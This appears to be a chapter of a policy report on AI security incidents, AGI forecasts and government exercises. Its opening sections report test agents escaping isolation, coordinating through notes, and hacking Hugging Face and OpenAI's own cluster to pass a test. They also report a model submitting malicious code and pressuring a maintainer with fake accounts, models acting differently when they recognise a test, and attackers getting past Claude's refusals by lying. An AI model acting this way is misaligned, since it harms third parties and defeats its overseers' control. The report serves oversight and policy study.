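OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of several models on 898 hacking problems. The models ran as agents, meaning that they could take long series of actions on a computer without help. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, with no internet access. The company already knew that models sometimes cheat on tasks, and METR, an outside organization, had given a more specific warning. After studying the most capable internal models at OpenAI and three other companies, METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

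The 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck on them rarely gave up. They found ways onto the internet, exchanged messages through a shared internal system, and looked for the answers elsewhere. Starting on 10 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and obtained credentials and some private data. They then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full administrative control of a research cluster. OpenAI says the events did not affect customer data.

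Most of the agents already had the right answers by then. They continued because they had read that the test also checked how a solver had found the answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores. The incident fits badly with Singer's formula, in which a threat requires intent. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face, and the agents had no grievance against it. They were trying to pass a test, so a planner looking for hostile aims would have missed the attack.

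One OpenAI team had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared system, and security staff rebuilt it. The leaders of that response did not know about the messages, so the hacking tests resumed and the agents soon started communicating again. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later, and the company took another day to connect the two events and learn that its models were responsible.

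The incident contradicted the assumption that separate copies of a model act independently. Individual agents retain little from one session to the next, but they used written notes to share discoveries and divide the work. Still, some got in each other's way, some refused to take part, and a few destroyed material to stop the transfer of private data.

The incident also contradicted a second assumption, that a company's safeguards cover its own research. OpenAI had a system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT could make attacks on infrastructure more than a hundred times rarer. An outsider who tested only the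 public product could easily have concluded that the danger was negligible.

### The AI Security Institute's test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine hacking test with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. AISI tests models this way to find out what they could do for someone who misused them. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems.

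Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI found 19 cases of unsanctioned action by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

Cyber Daily reported that the testers had mistakenly set tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. The testers had also assumed that models trained to behave well did not need to be told explicitly not to deceive people. Anticipating what models might do is a large part of AISI's job, but it said the behaviour was of "an extent and severity we did not anticipate".

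In October AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, for which researchers replayed the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, which is evidence against the reassuring explanation that it took the maintainer for a fictional character in an exercise. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Asking a model what it ought to do is therefore a poor way to predict how it will act during a long task.

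Planners can learn much less from another case that looks similar. On 29 July, a testing company called Irregular informed OpenAI of an incident during one of Irregular's own hacking exercises. According to OpenAI, Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access, and the fictional target in one test happened to share its name with a real internet domain. The mistake was mostly human, but a government that only counted incidents would give this one the same weight as the attack on Hugging Face.

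### Espionage and extortion with AI

People have also used AI for deliberate attacks. Tulsi Gabbard gave the Senate the example of an August 2025 extortion case. That November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described how a group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the group was working for the Chinese state.

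Before this, hackers were known to use chatbots mainly as advisers. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work in this campaign, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per target. The attackers got around Claude's refusals by lying about their purpose. They succeeded in only a few cases, and Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as secret. An operator who has to check every claimed success therefore saves less than 80 to 90 percent of the labour.

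This case fits the standard threat model far better than the July incidents do. The actor was a state with familiar aims, and AI mainly increased the number of targets a small team could attack at once. The model is weaker on warning. Anthropic discovered the campaign in September 2025 because the attackers were using its service, where it could see their activity. A group running a downloaded model on its own computers would leave no such record with the developer. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities of those in the July incident.

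Outsiders also had to rely on Anthropic for nearly all the details, since it did not publish technical traces that other defenders could compare with their own records. The company had reasons both to publicise the case, which showed off its monitoring, and to play it down, since its product had done the hacking. The basic claim is credible, but the estimate of how much of the work the AI did is harder to check.

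### The lattice cryptography results

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on results that an internal Claude model found. Lattice cryptography protects data with math problems about grids of points in very many dimensions. Governments are adopting it because these problems seem hard even for quantum computers, which could break much of the encryption now in use. Three of the papers supported the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth described a new attack.

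The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time. This describes how quickly the work grows as the problem gets larger. The following standard examples, which are not the formula for this attack, show the difference for a problem of size n = 1,000:

| Growth | Example | Approximate number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | n³ | 10⁹ |
| Quasi-polynomial | n^(log₂ n) | 10³⁰ |
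| Exponential | 2ⁿ | 10³⁰¹ |

Cutting the running time from exponential to quasi-polynomial is a major theoretical advance, but 10³⁰ steps is still far too many to carry out. An attacker would also need a powerful quantum computer, and the algorithm would have to solve the specific problem that protects the data.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main American lattice standards. The group expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to the new systems. NIST, the American standards agency, said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

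People trust a cipher largely because capable experts have tried to break it and failed. If an AI system can find an attack that those experts missed, their failure is weaker evidence that the cipher is secure. Even so, the institutions coped well because they had agreed standards, people qualified to judge an attack on them, and proofs that computers had already checked. Nobody had to take Anthropic's word for the mathematics. Since the panel's assessment also dates from November, its members presumably saw the work before publication.

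Anthropic chose to give defenders this warning, but a hostile government with the same result would have kept it secret. In the same week, American officials urged a faster switch to new encryption because of separate, unpublished discoveries about systems now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but outsiders could not check that judgement the way they could check the lattice proofs.

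### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at AI research automation is METR's review of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the data included scores for unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received permission to try those models.

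METR compared the current pace of improvement with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| What METR estimated or collected | Central figure | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks | About 2 times the earlier pace | 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR |
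| Growth of the benchmark index | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8; from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions |
| Growth of the index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | METR offers two explanations for the lower figure |
| Share of the current speed-up due to AI | About 80 percent | A guess, with substantial uncertainty |
| Staff's opinion of how much faster they work with AI | About 12 times | Informal polls; very loose evidence |

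The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The METR team did not all agree on the main conclusion, but they were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up.

The company's staff felt they were working twelve times faster, but its models were improving only about twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, shows how both figures might be roughly right. Cotra treats a model's ability as the result of training computing power and better methods. If each contributed half of the earlier progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to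 improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.

Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

pace of better methods = √(research work × computing power for experiments)

Tripling the left side with the same computers takes 3², or nine, times as much research work. Cotra raises this to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

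Squaring also magnifies the uncertainty. Under the same assumptions, METR's low figure of 1.3 implies about 2.6 times as much research work, and its high figure of 3 implies 25 times. The match with the staff's twelvefold estimate may therefore be partly luck. The calculation still explains why a large gain in individual productivity can produce a fairly modest gain in a company's progress, as the bottleneck formula would also suggest.

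### Judging Anthropic's claims from outside

The published assessment lacks most of the key evidence because METR agreed beforehand that Anthropic could redact non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic wanted to remove details that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable if the details really would have that effect, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping them from competitors.

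Anthropic's public statements were a poor substitute because they were firmer than the company's own conclusions. In August it told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. Brinsa writes that in a private version of that report, the company gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure might be higher.

In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is milder about the August report. In it, METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

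Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is an observed or expected doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In early November the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interpreted METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it. An amended filing on 10 November said that Anthropic had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

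Watching public products would not have settled the matter either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had made one jump and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration became much clearer once METR added the unreleased models. It surprised even professional forecasters. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call this much acceleration from AI "very unexpected".

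Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business and science committee, asked Anthropic for the full assessment on 27 November. The company refused on 4 December, though its head of UK and Ireland accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne replied the same day, saying that not publishing the material did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

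Byrne's distinction is a good one because publishing the evidence could help competitors, whereas a few cleared officials could read it without that risk, as they already do with weapons designs. Until officials can read it, a government has METR's judgement, which is valuable because METR saw the data and had no financial stake in the answer. But METR is one small organisation that depends on companies for access. A second team with the same access might have weighed the evidence differently, especially since METR's own staff disagreed.

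A government can still act on an uncertain estimate. A year of progress at the old pace would take about nine months if the pace rose by 30%, six months if it doubled and four months if it tripled. Any of these increases would make yearly threat assessments even more out of date.

### Frequency, damage and warning time

One confirmed case is enough to show that something can happen, so since July 2026 nobody can reasonably claim that AI agents can't leave a test environment and break into another company. But individual cases don't show how often something happens. AISI's 19 instances would be alarming in a hundred attempts and much less so in a hundred thousand. The known cases are also a biased sample, because they include only those that somebody noticed and chose to disclose.

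Researchers can learn more about how often a behavior occurs by turning an incident into an experiment, as OpenAI did when it compared test conditions with those in ChatGPT. Predicting what more capable models will do remains difficult. When AISI replayed its scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often, but their outputs more often described the scenario as a test, so the improvement may not carry over to real use.

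The consequences of these incidents depended partly on how well the particular defenders were prepared at the time. Hugging Face had not prepared for a group of cooperating AI agents. OpenAI has since isolated its test systems more strictly and now expects staff to stop an activity if they can't rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes, so the same conduct would probably achieve less today. None of the July targets was a military network or a power grid, and none of the attackers was trying to cause as much damage as possible. The limited harm is therefore weak evidence about what a determined enemy could do with the same models.

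The cases are more useful as evidence about warning, because they show where it failed to get through. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, 46 days before they ran code on Hugging Face's servers. That would be ample warning of almost any attack, but those who saw the signs were not the ones deciding whether to continue the tests, and no government saw them. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, wrote to the British AI minister to ask what reporting requirements apply to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A rule requiring companies to report serious containment breaches when they first noticed them might have given officials several weeks' notice in this case, provided that somebody at the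 company had recognised the breach as serious.

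## Forecasts, expert surveys and written scenarios

Even if companies had to report incidents promptly, a government would get only a few weeks' notice. It takes years to replace a country's encryption or to train specialist staff, so officials also ask forecasters when to expect AGI. Forecasters have to picture AGI before they can estimate when it will exist, so their forecasts also give some idea of what kind of AGI they have in mind.

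### A gap of 69 years between two similar questions

The largest survey of AI researchers took place in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the answers of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. A journal published the final version in October 2025, when the answers were two years old.

Some respondents estimated when HLMI, which covers every *task*, would be feasible. Others estimated when "full automation of labour" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to ignore how soon anyone would adopt the machines. Each person gave three dates with a probability for each. Grace's team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

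| Question | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labour (every occupation) | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years.

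Grace and colleagues don't know the reason. Before answering the labour question, people considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named a job that machines would take over last, which may have influenced their answers. They may have pictured a computer when they read "every task", but physical work on patients in a hospital when they read "surgeon". Some may also have considered adoption, despite being told not to.

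Either way, many respondents probably had no settled model of AGI. Someone with a clear picture of the machine would know whether it could operate on a patient, and the order of the questions wouldn't matter much. Another effect of wording supports this. The midpoint forecast for HLMI was 17 years away when people gave the year in which it would reach a certain probability, but 34 years away when they gave its probability by a certain year, although the definition was the same.

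The surveyed researchers' model of AI is clearer from the order in which they expected it to master different tasks than from the dates they gave. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals in 22, and solve problems like the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, in 27. When asked which jobs would be among the last to be automated, they most often named computing and mathematical ones (91 answers, compared with 56 for healthcare practitioners). In fact the mathematics became possible for AI first, within three years. The researchers may have assumed that whatever is hardest for people would also be hardest for machines.

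AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to the two questions. In the combined results, the median expert sees a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. The middle half of the experts put the chance by 2048 at between 1 and 60 percent. That range describes expert opinion better than any single year.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

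The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel every month so that it can track whether people change their minds, which it couldn't do if it questioned new people each time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project. The panel includes computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. The eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and 264 of the experts and superforecasters who took part had also completed the first, in summer 2025.

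In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's definition of AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour, a condition that most definitions don't include.

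The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047. These dates leave out the cases in which AGI doesn't arrive this century, so the experts' overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, and it reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s.

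The years 2039 and 2065 show how unsure a typical expert is, not how much experts disagree. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises first-round results that show the disagreement. The top quarter of experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040, while the bottom quarter gave 30 percent. The top quarter also expected drugs discovered by AI to make up half of the sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, and the bottom quarter expected a tenth.

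The panel also rated how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Experts gave the highest probability, 35 percent, to electricity's level, but they also gave 24 percent to agriculture's level and 11 percent to level 10, comparable to the rise of humans. Their average had risen by only 0.2 of a level in nine months, so most experts already thought AI would be very important. But their answers include outcomes as different as electricity and the rise of humans, which call for quite different security plans.

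The institute initially misreported one of the panel's best-known figures, saying that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. An expert who was certain that progress would be slower might still expect 23 percent of colleagues to disagree. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question also depends on the panel's later judgment, because a majority of the panel settles it. An expert could therefore expect AGI to exist in 2040 but expect the majority to recognize it only in 2050.

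### Forecasting sites and markets

Metaculus is a website that collects predictions from anyone who wants to take part and scores their accuracy. Sarma and colleagues report that its median predicted date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The site has to specify exactly what would settle each question. Its harder AGI question requires a single system to pass a long test of conversation in text, images and sound against expert judges, assemble a model car from instructions, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming.

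| Forecast | What has to happen | Who decides | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Nobody | 2047 |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all desk work, at up to five times the cost | A majority of the panel | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | One system passes a fixed list of tests | The site | About 2033 |

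Much of the difference between 2033 and 2050 could come from these criteria. A fixed list is easier to satisfy than "every occupation", and Sarma and colleagues think this makes the dates on such sites too early compared with surveys. The list also fits a defence ministry's needs poorly, since it includes a task involving model cars.

In markets where people bet real money, few want to tie it up for ten years, so a wealthy trader with a stake in an AI company could move the price cheaply. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, also complains about disputes over the wording that decides a bet. He reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, which makes good short-term forecasts much cheaper. It is not yet known whether they are as good at conditional questions, such as how one country's AGI programme would affect the chance of war.

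### How models turn assumptions into dates

A computing-power model treats AGI as something that appears once developers can train a model with enough computation. In outline,

years to wait = log(computing power needed / computing power used now) / log(yearly growth factor)

Developers have increased the computation used for leading models about four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues. The table applies three annual growth factors to invented shortfalls. A factor of 5 continues that trend, 2 represents a slowdown, and 15 combines the trend with methods that become three times as efficient every year.

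| Shortfall | Growth of 2 times a year | 5 times a year | 15 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | 10 years | 4.3 years | 2.6 years |
| A millionfold | 20 years | 8.6 years | 5.1 years |
| A billionfold | 30 years | 12.9 years | 7.7 years |

The shortfall is the least certain input. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, based the best-known model of this kind, from 2020, mainly on estimates of how much computation a human brain does. Those estimates differ by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has shown that matching the brain's computation is enough to match its abilities. Cotra's median forecast was about 2050. Analysts who update the growth rates in such models to reflect more recent trends get about 2030, without needing any new knowledge about the brain.

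Forecasting models based on computation contain very little information about what AGI would be able to do. Their builders assume beforehand that a certain amount of computation produces AGI, and use the model only to estimate when it will arrive.

Takeoff models begin at the point where AI starts to help with AI research. Suppose people need a year to develop each new generation of AI, so four generations take 48 months. If each generation made research 1.5 times as fast as before, the four would take 12 + 8 + 5.3 + 3.6 months, or about 29 in total. If each generation doubled the speed, the four would take 22.5 months. Tom Davidson of Forethought published the most influential model of this kind in 2023. He found that, under a wide range of assumptions, AI might go from speeding up research slightly to being able to replace the researchers in a few years instead of decades.

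Davidson's result depends mostly on how fast AI can take over research tasks and whether there are some it still can't do. If computing power for experiments is the bottleneck, each generation adds less speed and the total gets closer to 48 months. In 2023 people had to guess these inputs. Modellers now have one measurement to use, METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. It covers only one company, and the pace may not last.

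Several forecasters changed their dates after METR published that estimate. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects their reactions. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months and wants companies to pause. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Many others remain sceptical. Defence One, a news site for the American military, covered the new predictions under a headline beginning "I was seriously wrong" (Croxton, 2026), so officials who don't follow AI research will have seen them too.

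### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but some shorter-term AI forecasts can now be checked. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

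| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80 percent success | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in spring 2026 |
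| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4 percent by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7 percent |
| Effects on GDP and employment | No large effects yet (most forecasters) | No large effects yet |

The forecasters were most wrong about what AI could do, less wrong about how much people would use it, and right about the wider economy. This is awkward for security planners because some of the dangers they worry about depend on capability alone.

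The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7 percent. He says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

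Todd's results come from one unusually fast period. Anyone who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate then, including company leaders who predict it partly to attract investors. Several of the misses also share a cause, because the same improvement in reasoning raised scores in both mathematics and programming, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence that forecasters are biased.

Predictions over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. The worst miss was on Cybench, a set of hacking problems and the test that matters most to a defence ministry. The median forecast there was 62 percent, and the best model reached 82.

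### Disagreement that survives a shared definition

Some of the disagreement about AGI would disappear if everyone answered the same question. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, two descriptions of nearly the same thing produced forecasts 69 years apart, and a stricter test on Metaculus would probably make the forecast date there later.

But experts also disagree about events that need hardly any definition, such as solving a Millennium Prize problem. The panel's top and bottom quarters gave that probabilities of 81 and 30 percent. Discussion may not do much to reduce such disagreement. In a tournament described by Sarma and colleagues, superforecasters and specialists discussed the risks from AI for months and still disagreed substantially at the end.

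Economists disagree about the effects of AI even when they assume the same rate of progress. In a March 2026 study by Karger and colleagues, reported in InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, economists estimated what share of American adults would be working or looking for work in 2050 if AI progress were rapid. The median estimate was 55 percent, compared with 62.6 percent in 2025. The 10th percentile was 45.5 percent and the 90th was 61 percent, only slightly below the 2025 level.

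A Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey of 350 experts found a split that matters even more for security. Forty-six percent expected that only a few actors would still be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54 percent expected this ability to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Few chose anything in between. CFR thinks the two camps have incompatible models of progress, with one expecting better AI to keep requiring bigger and more expensive computers and the other expecting new methods or chips to make it cheap.

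A planner would need to know which camp is right before filling in the "actor" entry of a threat model. If the first is right, intelligence agencies can watch a handful of companies and data centres. If the second is right, the "malicious mentor" that Jim Mitre described to the Senate could run on equipment nobody is watching. Neither an exact date for AGI nor a better definition would settle which camp is right.

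### Written scenarios

A written scenario describes how one event could lead to another, without estimating how likely the whole sequence is. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each generation of AI agents to speed up work on the next. China steals one of the models, and the two countries race. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which OpenBrain slows down.

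Unlike a survey, a written scenario can show a planner that the theft of a model might matter more than the arrival of AGI, or that the government might have to decide within weeks whether to step in. But detail can make a scenario seem more believable than it is. If a scenario had ten steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before, the probability of the whole story would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. The scenario discussed here also follows the course of events its writers thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast.

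*AI 2027* has been fairly accurate so far. Todd estimates that real progress has run at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, an event the scenario places in December 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. The scenario's revenue figure was too low, though. It had the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

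That success is weaker support for the later chapters than it looks. A commenter in *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, was sceptical of the scenario but expected much the same technical progress until the start of 2027. The commenter's forecast diverged from the scenario when OpenBrain's second agent becomes almost as good as the best people at designing and carrying out experiments. Events up to 2026 therefore can't show whether the commenter or the scenario is right. TasteVal is more relevant to their disagreement, because Claude Opus 5.5 has already beaten recruited experts at choosing experiments on small, tidy problems.

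RAND has published eight AGI futures, which differ in how centralised AGI development is and who gains power from it. Reading several side by side makes it harder to mistake one for a prediction, though a reader might wrongly assume that all eight are equally likely. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops. Such a framework is useful even to readers who distrust every forecast of when AGI will arrive, because they can ask how a country would turn better AI into power without knowing the date.

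### How much warning forecasts give

Forecasts of AGI have tended to lag events. The central date for HLMI moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years in the year when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is quicker because it meets monthly, but its experts were still predicting a time horizon of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 when METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The forecasters who changed their minds in November did so because of data Anthropic already had.

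Researchers have also found limited evidence that forecasts have long tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years away, whatever the year. The Metaculus forecast doesn't fit this pattern, since it moved from 50 years away to about seven. The expert panel's median forecast in 2026 was 24 years away, almost the same as the 2023 survey's forecast for HLMI. This may be a coincidence, because the questions differ.

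Some forecasters have also estimated how soon after AGI arrived machines would greatly surpass people. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the older survey by Müller and Bostrom, the median respondent saw a 10 percent chance of this happening within two years of HLMI and a 75 percent chance within thirty. If that is right, the arrival of HLMI would serve as the warning, and governments would probably have years to respond, though they might have months if Christiano is right. The estimates also varied by group, with people at a conference on AGI putting the chance within thirty years at 90 percent and the most cited AI researchers putting it at 50 percent.

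Forecasts are more useful as warnings when they cover a year or less and concern something measurable. FrontierMath scores rose from 2 percent in late 2024 to about 40 percent a year later. Anyone following them would have had some notice that AI was becoming good at mathematics, at a time when the median researcher still didn't expect it to solve a famous problem until the 2050s.

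## How officials have handled AGI in exercises and in law

When a company or a rival state claims to have AGI, government officials will have to decide how to respond. RAND rehearses that decision in its "Day After AGI" exercises. Ten to 16 people play the cabinet-level officials who advise the American president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players have two hours to recommend a course of action to the president, and the crisis usually gets worse halfway through.

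RAND had used this method before on a threat that officials did not yet understand well. Its *Strategic Information Warfare* describes exercises in which national security officials and people from the telecommunications industry dealt with a fictional information-warfare crisis during a regional conflict. Rich Girven of RAND describes the goal of the AGI exercises as preparedness rather than prediction. He counted 52 sessions in about a year, covering nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, with about 13 players a session.

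### Two Moonshots

"Two Moonshots" opens with a report from American intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within 12 months. Players who believe the report know China's intent and budget, but they don't know whether the plan can work, because that depends on how hard AGI is to build.

In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks the government for direct support. It has crossed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI. The players can't test the model during a two-hour meeting, and the company has an interest in persuading them that the claim is true.

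RAND ran this scenario six times. Players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Given the same briefing, someone who pictures AGI as a very good office worker might expect years of gradual adoption, while someone who pictures a system that can build its own successor might expect the decisive events within weeks.

Players also disagreed about whether AGI would bring a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain in power for whoever gets a technology first. Those who expected one wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players' views on this also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American developers but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about AI safety than about falling behind were willing to give up some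 of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

Each of these positions makes sense if the player is right about AGI. It would be foolish to risk a war over a six-month lead, but a permanent lead might look worth a great deal of risk. The players wanted the government to be able to find out quickly which kind of lead AGI would bring. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) has since offered a framework for telling a temporary lead from one that reinforces itself. The framework is about economic dominance, so a player who feared a disarming strike would need a different analysis.

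Players often favoured more investment and looser energy rules to help American companies. They also discussed giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. If the company's claim turns out to be false, data sharing would be much harder to reverse than looser energy rules, because a government can't take back secrets that a company has already used to train a model.

### Robot Insurgency

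RAND played "Robot Insurgency" four times in 2025. It begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies, which has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible, and the players' advice changed completely with the suspect:

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | China's role |
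|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall a move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

The players considered these responses mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. They all wanted faster ways to identify an attacker, which is unsurprising because RAND's designers had withheld the attacker's identity. The more useful finding is that a wrong guess could start a war with the country whose help the United States most needed.

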